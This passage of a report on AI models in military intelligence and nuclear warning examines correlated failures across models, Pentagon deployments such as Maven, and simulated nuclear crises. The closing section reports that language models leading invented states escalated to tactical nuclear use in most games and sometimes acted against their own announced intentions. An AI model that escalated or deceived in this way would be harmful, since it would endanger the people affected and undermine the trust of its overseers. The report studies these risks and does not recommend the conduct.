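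Such an update affects one provider's customers, so tools from a second provider would be a useful check. A ministry that runs its own fixed copy of a model can also decide when to update. Adapting the model on classified data would not necessarily remove a new fault, and the ministry would have to repeat the adaptation and testing for each version it adopted. Refusing updates also has a drawback, because central updates let a provider repair a fault everywhere within days, though that is still far too slow for an officer with 15 minutes to judge an alarm.

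### When one tool quotes another

Tools can also agree because one has repeated another's output, which intelligence staff call circular reporting. Suppose a translation tool turns "the exercise begins at dawn" into "the attack begins at dawn". A second tool includes the line in a daily summary. A third reads both the translation and the summary, and reports that two sources indicate an attack. An officer who receives all three documents has three warnings based on the same mistranslated sentence.

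This is a cascade, so the tools don't have to share a weakness, but it also makes one error look like several confirmations. The Pravda network creates the same impression across websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network produces no original content and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A tool that counted web pages could therefore find dozens of sources for one claim. Lawfare, a publication on national security, describes how AI systems that summarise such pages reinforce the falsehood. The risk extends to defence products. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a contractor that advertised software for drafting targeting reports from publicly available information.

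Adding providers or adapting models on classified data would not prevent circular reporting, because even an accurate model will repeat false claims when it summarizes a false report. Staff need a record of where each statement first came from so that they can count original observations instead of documents.

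## Tests of whether using different models restores independence

A defence ministry worried about shared faults could buy models from several providers, have different AI systems write its software, or keep one warning channel free of foundation models. Researchers have tested combinations of different models and of different programs on many tasks, starting with programs that people wrote for a missile-defence problem.

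### Twenty-seven programs for one interceptor

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. (Engineers call voting among such programs N-version programming.) They had 27 students at two American universities, each working alone, write a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. Each program had to read up to 100 radar points, check 15 geometrical conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. It also had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

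The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million simulated inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would equal about twenty years of service.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so about 127 times, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.5, far above the 2.33 required.

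Shared habits among classmates could not explain the common faults, because all those the researchers had analysed involved programs from both universities. Experience did not prevent them either, since the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others. Some of the mistakes were in geometry. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision.

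That example also shows that programs with the same fault may rarely fail together. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but more than one of them failed on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson also report, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that many faults behind simultaneous failures looked unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs. Eckhardt and Lee's theory of uneven difficulty allows for this. Engineers who only search two warning programs for identical mistakes will therefore miss some of the ways the programs can fail together, so they need to run both on the same inputs.

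Voting still reduced the average failure rate about seventeenfold, from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three. But the published failure counts imply that groups of three independent programs would have failed only about once in a million inputs. A designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of about 40.

### The dispute over the experiment

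Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, argued that the students had followed a casual process and that strict development rules would have removed most of the faults. His former students objected that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Avizienis and Michael Lyu added that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. In their own project, six teams wrote a program in six languages from a 64-page specification. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

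Knight and Leveson answered most of these criticisms well. Their programs were far more reliable than the UCLA programs with published failure rates, although they conceded that one comparison might be unfair because UCLA may have chosen difficult inputs. The six-language project had counted identical faults but had not published a test of whether failures coincided. Its long specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which would have made the programs more alike. Most persuasively, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and again found that failures were not independent.

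The one criticism that still holds is that students writing a few hundred lines of code are a poor stand-in for professionals building a warning system. Knight and Leveson agreed that their result applied to one problem and might not extend to others, and it does not show how strongly failures coincide in industrial software. But they also cited a report of common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in use in Europe, so there was no good reason to expect professionals to avoid such faults.

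### The same problem with AI programmers

AI agents have made the experiment easier to repeat. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the original specification to five agent systems running 23 models, and asked each combination for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. It then ran those 48 programs on a million inputs.

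| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs, single program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, in fact | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures per million, voting in threes | about 40 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

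Coincident failures were 3.7 times as common as expected if the programs failed independently. This ratio is misleadingly low compared with the students' tenfold excess, because one program failed 10,469 times. A program that fails so often will coincide with others by chance, and it accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincidences expected under independence. Among the Rust programs alone, there were 419 coincident failures, when about 5 would be expected under independence.

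The AI programs were better than the students' programs individually but worse when voting in groups of three. Voting cut their average failures by two-thirds, which was worthwhile but much less than the reduction in 1986. The published counts are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs, which would make any group containing two of them fail on those inputs too. Voting removed almost every other failure, including those of the worst program.

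The main cause was one geometry mistake. Two of the conditions ask whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program should find the smallest circle that covers them. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Among pairs of programs from different agent systems that could be compared, 55 percent failed on exactly the same inputs, against 65 percent of pairs from the same system.

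The result depends so heavily on one mistake that another specification could give a very different figure. Ron and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and this decades-old problem may have been in the models' training data. The experiment is good evidence that programs written by different AI companies' models can share a serious fault, but it doesn't reliably show how often they will.

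It also bears on the second way shared faults can enter nuclear warning, through AI-written code. If one coding agent made such a mistake in the routines that fit a missile's track, the satellite and radar programs could both misjudge the same trajectory. But finished code stays the same until somebody changes it, so engineers can inspect it and rerun it on years of recorded data.

Having different models write the code partly restores independence. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by twelve models on 224 contest problems. They measured how much voting by a group of programs improved on the group's average member, as a share of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of five programs from different models achieved 44 percent of that improvement,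 and groups from a single model achieved 24 percent. Changing the programming language made less difference, and rewording the instructions made almost none.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary ones. This is discouraging for nuclear warning, where the cases that matter most are unusual. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different failure patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, so the programs looked more diverse than they were. Stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, the opposite of the trend that Kim and Goel and their colleagues found on exam questions. However, the twelve models did not include the largest leading systems.

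### Mixed groups of AI judges

A tool that interprets intelligence has to choose between competing accounts, and the closest test of groups of different models used a similar task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to judge which of two responses to a question was better, and compared their choices with a trusted answer key. They tested six leading commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and five small open-weight models.

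The errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42 on 400 pairs of responses. The average for three Google models was 0.40, so changing provider did not lower the correlation. The average between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

A ministry might conclude that it should pair its best model with a small, unrelated one. The correlation makes that look better than it is. The leading models were wrong on about 11 percent of cases and the small ones on about 34 percent. From these averages it is possible to estimate what a second model would add:

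| Second model | Share of the first model's errors it gets right | Cases on which the two disagree | Disagreements in which the first model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, another provider (correlation 0.42) | 52% | 11% | 50% |
| Small open model (correlation 0.07) | 57% | 35% | 18% |
| Equally accurate and fully independent | 89% | 20% | 50% |

The small model catches only slightly more of the first model's errors than the second leading model does, but it disagrees with the first model three times as often, and in most of those disagreements the first model was right. Across 20 such judgements in a crisis, the small model would disagree with the first on about seven, and the second leading model on about two. An officer with 15 minutes to assess an attack might reasonably start ignoring the small model, and would then miss the few errors it catches.

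Majority votes show the same trade-off. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. A vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 percent. Diversity helps most when the members are about equally good. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the leading models had much less of an advantage, and the mixed group did best, at 71.3 percent.

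Average correlation can also hide shared errors. Hossain and colleagues kept the judges' votes fixed and altered the answer key so that a vulnerable subgroup of judges was wrong together on up to a fifth of the cases. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges appeared more independent even though their majority decisions had become less reliable. A safer test for a ministry is Chen's joint failure rate together with a count of how often the majority is wrong.

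### When the vote loses to its best member

A larger mixture did worse still on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from twelve providers on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of them, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

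Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors, and point out that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. But fifteen people guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7 percent of the time, so that figure is not evidence that the group collectively knew the law. Weak members also explain part of the result, since the worst model was right on only 58 percent of questions and its vote counted as much as the best model's.

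The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost ten percentage points better than their average. It was a poor choice only for someone who already knew which model was best. The same was true of the coding tests. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, no combination beat the best single model, and in Ron and colleagues' experiment, every program from OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry tests was free of failures.

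A ministry can rank nuclear warning models on exercises, test launches and past false alarms, but it has no record of real nuclear attacks to rank them on. The model that ranks first may therefore not be the best one in a real attack. This is a good reason to keep more than one strong model, even if a vote among them scores slightly lower in peacetime tests than the best single model.

### Choosing models that fail differently

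If a provider's name is a poor guide to independence, a ministry needs another way to choose. Tieman and Markou's finding that models with similarly structured writing share more wrong answers suggests one. To measure the similarity, they collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the texts with a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance is

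(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Two texts that share many patterns compress well together, which makes the distance between them small. The researchers also scrambled each text and subtracted the part of the distance that the scrambled versions accounted for, so the measure reflected the order of the characters and not just how often each appeared.

The relationship between distance and shared failure held on all ten sets of test questions after the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95 percent interval from −0.309 to −0.122. Similarity of meaning had no clear relationship with shared failure when the researchers controlled only for accuracy, so two models can write about different things and still share failures.

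The method needs no access to a model's weights and no secret test data, so a ministry could use it with little effort to choose which combinations of models to test. The ministry would still need to test them, because the relationship is weak and Tieman and Markou studied only pairs. They did not test whether a group chosen this way makes fewer mistakes.

### What no mixture can learn from the same records

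Some shared failures would occur whichever models were chosen, because the training data lacks the information needed to avoid them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* works out when several models trained on the same dataset can avoid failing together, and it distinguishes two causes of error. One is the random choices made in training, such as a network's starting weights. If these lead a model to get a case wrong, retraining may produce a model that gets it right. The other is a dataset that is unrepresentative of that kind of case, and retraining on it helps little.

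The paper's central example is a rare type of case that makes up a share p of all cases. The chance that N independently collected records include none of them is (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose one missile movement in a thousand is of an unusual, harmless kind. An archive of 1,000 movements has a 37 percent chance of containing no example, and every model trained on it might then misread the next such movement. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes about 4,600 records, and to 0.1 percent about 6,900. The paper proves that for some problems, training more models cannot replace collecting this extra data.

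This is a worst-case result, and it assumes that new records keep arriving from the same source as the old ones. Nuclear warning is less favourable because archives contain no nuclear missile attacks, so p is zero and collecting more of the same records would never supply one. Simulated attacks can fill that gap only as well as their designers understand real attacks, and models trained on the same simulator would share its errors. Software based on the physics of missile flight does not need records of past attacks to recognise one, which is one reason to keep it.

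### How reactors, aircraft and railways handle it

Engineers in other safety-critical fields assess diversity rather than assume that different suppliers will make different mistakes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) covers common-cause failure from hidden design defects in reactors' digital controls. In an earlier revision, the NRC warned that software errors could defeat the redundancy that duplicate hardware provides. Companies applying for approval must assess whether their design has enough diversity and enough separate layers of protection, and the guidance tells NRC staff how to judge that assessment. Regulators elsewhere agree that such protection is necessary but accept different ways of demonstrating it, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019).

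A ministry could adopt this procedure without knowing β for its warning channels. It could require each supplier to list the models, training data and coding tools that its product shares with other channels, and to explain what would still work if any of them were faulty.

Knight and Leveson describe how two different programs, running on different microprocessors, controlled the wing slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. If the programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected, and the crew could continue the flight and land using backup procedures. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed.

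Both systems could treat disagreement as a reason to stop, because stopping was safe. Nuclear warning has no equally safe response. Requiring agreement risks missing an attack, while acting on either alarm means that every weak model adds false alarms. The dual phenomenology rule is closer to requiring agreement, which seems right while a state's forces could survive an attack and retaliate. But officials need to decide in advance how to handle each kind of disagreement, because they would have no time to debate it during an alert.

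Diversity also cannot justify the reliability figures that designers want to quote. Knight and Leveson note that US aviation rules in practice allow a critical system no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between programs at such low failure rates, and that other arguments for assuming independence are too weak.

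### A channel with no foundation model

The most direct way to limit the damage from a shared model is to keep one complete channel from sensor to assessment that uses no AI model. Most of this channel already exists in the United States, where missile warning software is still rule-based, according to Mishra and Reiner. The United States would need to preserve it as AI tools spread. The channel would give officers the kind of check that showed the 1979 attack warning to be false.

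Even with the model removed from the software, AI summaries could still influence how officers read a radar track, so staff on the model-free channel should record their judgement before they see the AI tools' conclusions. Their software also needs protection from faults in AI-written code. People could write and review its critical parts, or a different coding agent could write the code and staff could test the results against the other channel's software.

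Nobody has published a comparison of errors between foundation models and conventional warning software, so the benefit is only a reasonable inference. The benefit depends on how much their difficult cases overlap. A rule-based program and a foundation model could both misread an ambiguous infrared image, much as the ten classifiers in the hyperspectral experiment misread the same pixels, so the model-free channel should have its own sensor data wherever possible.

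Conventional software also covers only part of the problem. It can report that a missile is rising and where it is likely to land, but it cannot explain why a brigade has left its base or whether a leader's threat is serious. For those questions, the alternative to a foundation model is a human analyst working from original reports. Analysts are slower and can make the same mistakes as colleagues with similar training. The Pentagon's move to several providers may reduce the faults that belong to one company's model. To guard against faults common to all of them, a ministry would have to keep paying analysts to do by hand some of the work it bought the AI tools to speed up.

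## Which models armed forces use, and how concentrated that use is

The United States is again the best-documented nuclear state. Its forces now use foundation models widely for office work and in command systems outside the nuclear chain. No public record shows one inside the nuclear warning system.

The evidence comes in four grades. An official's statement that a tool is in use counts as a confirmed deployment. A contract or tender shows only that a force bought a tool or wanted to buy one. A research paper may describe a prototype that nobody fielded. The remaining claims are inferences from how organisations share data and staff.

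### Office work

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. From its launch in December 2025 until the end of August 2026, it offered only Google's Gemini. It then added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three may handle sensitive but unclassified material, and the military version of ChatGPT is meant for paperwork on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

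This deployment is confirmed. Most of it is not closely connected to missile warning, but it can reach a large share of what officials read. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, one official describes refusing to look at any staff product that has not been through an AI tool at least once. Another complains that the portal cannot run agents or work inside an email inbox.

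Adding models reduces concentration only if people spread their work across them. If sᵢ is the share of documents that go through model i, the chance that two documents picked at random went through the same model is the sum of the sᵢ². That chance is 33 percent with three equally used models, and 66 percent if one model handles 80 percent of the documents and two others handle 10 percent each. Officials have named the models on GenAI.mil, but Vincent's reports don't include usage figures for each one.

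### The Maven Smart System

Maven is closer to military decisions. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. The software company Palantir is its main integrator, the contractor that joins the parts into one working system. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) describes how Maven combines sensor and intelligence feeds in a single interface, where users can identify targets, weigh responses and track the results. The Joint Staff, the combatant commands and parts of the intelligence community use it.

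Use of Maven Smart System grew quickly during the war with Iran. It had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September, according to the senior Pentagon official James Mazol in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In March the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. By October the Marine Corps had made Maven available to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

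Stanley said that Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, as Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Maven now covers logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as intelligence.

Merging such tools saves staff time moving between systems and lets a commander see munitions stocks beside the targets. But for common-mode failure, the merger matters more than the number of users. If the older tools processed data separately, analysts could sometimes catch an error in one by checking another. Two commands that both use Maven may see the same processed picture, as SAC and the Pentagon did in 1979, when NORAD's computers showed them the same false attack. Nobody has published how independent the replaced tools were, so the loss of protection is inferred and could be small.

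### The break with Anthropic

The Pentagon's classified systems relied heavily on Anthropic's model, Claude, until a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to bar uses connected with fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. Around the end of February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district judge called the designation and related actions "illegal and baseless". A second case, under a different law, was still before an appeals court in mid-September.

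Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that by then about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other providers, and that all of the Maven and Palantir work had moved months earlier. He also said that, regardless of the dispute, it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model".

That admission is the clearest official evidence of concentration in any nuclear state. It must refer mainly to classified work, because GenAI.mil was running on Gemini at the time. The Pentagon had at least two providers, but each of these large systems relied on one.

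Michael wanted several models so as to keep up with the best ones. He argued that the lead changes every month or even every week, and that a single supplier might fall behind. An unnamed official gave Vincent a commercial reason, to avoid being locked in to one vendor. Neither mentioned that two models might make the same mistake.

The omission affects how the Pentagon is likely to use its new models. Michael said that Maven users preferred recent versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both, and that each model has different strengths depending on the mission. He seems to be describing users who choose one model for each job. A cross-check would require giving the same job to two models and recording when they disagree. Even then, a second provider's model would repeat many of the first one's errors, as the tests of mixed groups showed.

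The migration also gives a rough idea of how long it takes to remove a model that has spread through classified systems. After more than six months of what Vincent calls a fast-tracked effort, a tenth of the work still had not moved. If engineers found a dangerous shared fault in a model, they could presumably switch off the worst-affected tools at once, but staff might have to work without them for months.

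### What stays shared when the model changes

Replacing Claude changed one layer of Maven. Several others can still carry a common fault:

- **The integrator.** Palantir's software decides which data reach the model and how the answer appears on the screen. A fault there would affect every model behind the interface.
- **The data feeds.** Two models that receive the same mislabelled satellite image start from the same mistake.
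- **The Pentagon's own algorithms.** Stanley said that his department develops algorithms and distributes them to users. A new language model does not necessarily replace these.
- **Secure computing.** Mazol said that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and that secure capacity is one of its biggest problems. Several models may therefore have to share the same few facilities.

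The integrator and the common interface are confirmed, but shared cloud services and chips are inferred, because public accounts of Maven's migration do not identify the data centres or processors behind each model.

Bad data or a fault in the integrator's software would be harder to notice than a power cut at a data centre, because ChatGPT and Grok could both return fluent, matching and wrong answers. An officer who compared those answers would not be checking the data or software that both models relied on.

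### AI in American nuclear warning

Nuclear command covers more than warning. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists its five functions in US doctrine as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. An AI tool can therefore serve nuclear command without affecting whether anyone believes an attack is under way. For example, TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles* reports that the Air Force wants an AI interface for Minuteman III maintenance records, which are scattered across 60 disconnected systems. The interface would fall under force management, and the Air Force has so far only requested it.

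Warning falls under situation monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command, Control, and Communications Systems* reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, while AI for decision support remains a possibility. This fits loosely with Mishra and Reiner's description of missile warning software as rule-based, since a narrow program that sorts infrared signals is very different from a general language model. General Stephen Davis, who commands the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, gave one reason why foundation models have probably not got further when he told the Senate in Davis (2026), *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, that the nuclear command systems the President relies on have a Cold War-era architecture.

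*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), published in November by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, gives a similar account. Existing warning systems are semi-automated. They detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the results. Agahi describes most uses of AI as possible or in development. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

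Some of these tools could make warning safer. In 1980, NORAD had no way to see the false numbers its own equipment was sending out, and a program watching for strange outputs might have found the faulty chip sooner. Such a program would be most useful if it shared nothing with the software that interprets the sensor data. Agahi's main reservation is that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to decide whether the launch is a threat.

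Officials have mostly described intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions, according to *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed integrating AI and autonomous systems among the changes under way alongside nuclear modernisation, according to Salem in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. Neither statement identifies a model or the step in the warning process where it would be used.

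The wording on human control also varies. Strategic Command has promised to keep a person "in the loop" for critical actions, which normally means someone must approve them. Air Force and Space Force officers quoted in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* wanted humans in the loop or at least on it. A person on the loop supervises and can intervene, but the system does not wait for approval. The officers agreed that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons, but under their looser wording a machine could still do much of the work before that decision.

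### A request that comes close to warning

The public project closest to AI-based missile warning is a request from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* invited proposals by 24 September 2026 for software that would combine satellite images, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The software must produce results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two, and would send them to people's screens and directly to automated command systems.

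The Pentagon request described in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) is at most a search for prototypes. It does not mention nuclear warning, and the article treats it as a missile-defence project. But a single program would interpret radar, satellite data and intelligence together, which is the arrangement most likely to undermine dual phenomenology if warning officers came to rely on it.

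DIU asked for some useful safeguards. Suppliers must show where each piece of data came from, attach confidence scores, and document their models and training data so that the government can evaluate them. Records of origin would help analysts spot circular reporting. However, the request does not require suppliers to compare their software's errors with those of other warning tools, or to disclose which foundation models it shares with those tools. Adding these requirements would take little extra work, because suppliers already have to write the documentation.

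### China

Public evidence of Chinese military use comes mainly from research papers and tenders. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's openly released Llama model. They fine-tuned the adapted model, ChatBIT, to answer military questions for intelligence work and operational decisions. Their paper describes a research prototype and did not establish that any unit had put it into service.

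Chinese military tenders suggest a shift toward Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. These are decent evidence that Chinese units wanted DeepSeek but weak evidence of how much they use it, because a tender is an attempted purchase that may not end in delivery, and the most sensitive projects are unlikely to appear in public.

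Neither report shows that China uses a foundation model in nuclear warning. The Jamestown Foundation found interest in AI for early warning among Chinese experts, which makes such use plausible, but naming DeepSeek or any other model would be an inference from very little evidence. Whether the two sides could share a weakness depends on how closely these models are related to American ones.

### Other nuclear states

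Britain and France both have access to American-style command software through NATO, which announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven for its operational headquarters. In September 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence also announced a partnership with Palantir covering planning and targeting. Both purchases involve Palantir as the integrator, but they don't establish that the systems use the same model.

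In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry also announced a framework agreement giving the forces access to models from the French company Mistral, running on French infrastructure. This may give France some independence from American providers, although Mistral, like them, trains on public text.

The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, had greatly increased its military use of Microsoft and OpenAI models after October 2023. Intelligence staff used Microsoft's cloud to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports of mass surveillance. As in the American dispute, the supplier had its own limits on how a government could use its products.

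There is much less public information about Russia, India and Pakistan. None of the three has publicly identified a foundation model in its nuclear warning or command system, so any statement about how concentrated their use is would be a guess.

| Country or body | Tool or model | Work | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil | Office | Confirmed deployment |
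| United States | Maven, with commercial language models | Intelligence, targeting, command | Confirmed deployment |
| United States | Simpler AI in warning sensors | Nuclear warning | Reported deployment, not a foundation model |
| United States | DIU's data-fusion software | Space and missile threats | Prototype sought |
| China | DeepSeek, Qwen | Various military uses | Attempted purchase |
| China | ChatBIT, based on Llama | Military questions and answers | Research prototype |
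| NATO | Maven | Command | Purchase |
| Britain | Palantir software, model not identified | Planning, targeting | Purchase |
| France | Mistral | General military use | Purchase |
| Israel | OpenAI models through Microsoft | Intelligence | Deployment reported by the press |
| Russia, India, Pakistan | None publicly identified | Nuclear warning and command | No basis for a grade |

### How an ordinary tool could shape a nuclear assessment

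Intelligence enters the warning chain at the correlation step, so a tool can influence an assessment without being part of the warning system. For example, a regional command and Strategic Command's intelligence staff might use the same model, get the same misreading of a missile exercise, and both pass it on to the officers doing the correlation.

The effect can be large even if the sensors and their software are unchanged. In the earlier two-channel example with β = 0.1, two alarms raised the estimated chance of an attack from one in a million to about 1 percent. If mistaken intelligence had already put the starting estimate at one in 10,000, the same two alarms would raise it to about 50 percent.

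The first link in this route is nearly confirmed for Maven. Mazol told Harper that the Pentagon is extending it to "all the commands", and Strategic Command is one of them, though he did not name it. The later links are inferences, and no public record shows a Maven summary influencing a missile warning conference.

AI could also enter nuclear warning through missile defence. Strategic Command remains responsible for the integrity of the warning system, but Space Command now runs the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses their data. *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll's written answers to the Senate before he took over Strategic Command, describes the two commands working together on the requirements for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, including those for warning and attack assessment. Military leaders see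 an important role for AI in Golden Dome's command system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. Software bought to aim interceptors could therefore supply data to the people who judge whether a nuclear attack is under way.

Correll also supported feeding the warning system data from "non-traditional sensors", those outside the established network. More sensors could improve warning and fill gaps in coverage. But if AI software turns each new sensor's output into a report, apparent sources could multiply faster than independent ones.

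The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes an earlier stage, "left of launch", which covers efforts to predict a missile launch and prevent it by cyberattack, sabotage or a strike. An AI tool that wrongly predicted a launch could prompt action before any warning satellite had detected anything, so the infrared and radar check would never be applied. The article argues from contracts and commanders' statements that such tools are heading for nuclear uses. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence does not establish that any such tool has been deployed for those uses.

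All these routes have obstacles. Correll promised to certify and test end to end the systems in the warning network, and officers may give little weight to an unexplained intelligence summary when they have clear sensor data. But certification would probably not cover a general intelligence tool at another command, because that tool is formally outside the network. The simplest protection would be to label every assessment that reaches a warning centre with the names of the models used to produce it.

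### What the records cannot show

Secrecy makes public evidence less complete for nuclear warning than for widely used tools. Officials announce new tools for 100,000 users but have little reason to describe the software in a missile warning centre. Public accounts of nuclear warning don't mention a foundation model, but that is weak evidence that none is used there. The age of the equipment makes it fairly believable that none is.

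Product names also don't show how a ministry divides work among its models. A ministry with contracts for four models might use one for nearly all its intelligence summaries, give each command a different model, or have two models read every important report. These arrangements would have very different rates of joint failure, but the public contracts could look the same.

Openly released models are even harder to trace. Anyone can download Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek and run a private copy, so the provider may not know that an army is using it. The army can rename the model after fine-tuning, as ChatBIT's developers did, and a later buyer may never learn which model it was based on.

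## Simulated crises: do different models lean the same way?

Contracts can show which models armed forces buy, but not how those models behave when two nuclear states confront each other. Since 2024, researchers have studied this in simulations where models lead imaginary states or advise real ones, recording how often the models choose force.

Common-mode failure requires models to err on the same cases, and two models can both tend to choose force without doing so. Most crisis simulations report only averages, which don't show whether errors coincide. Suppose two models each raise a false alarm on 10 of 100 harmless events. The number of joint false alarms would be ten if they erred on the same events, zero if they erred on different ones, and about one if their errors were independent.

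### A common readiness to escalate

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models played invented nations. Most escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. In the same year, Lamparth and co-authors compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis that offered no nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the scenario's wording.

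Payne's own experiment set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 games. In each game, two models led invented nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War rivals. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

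At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

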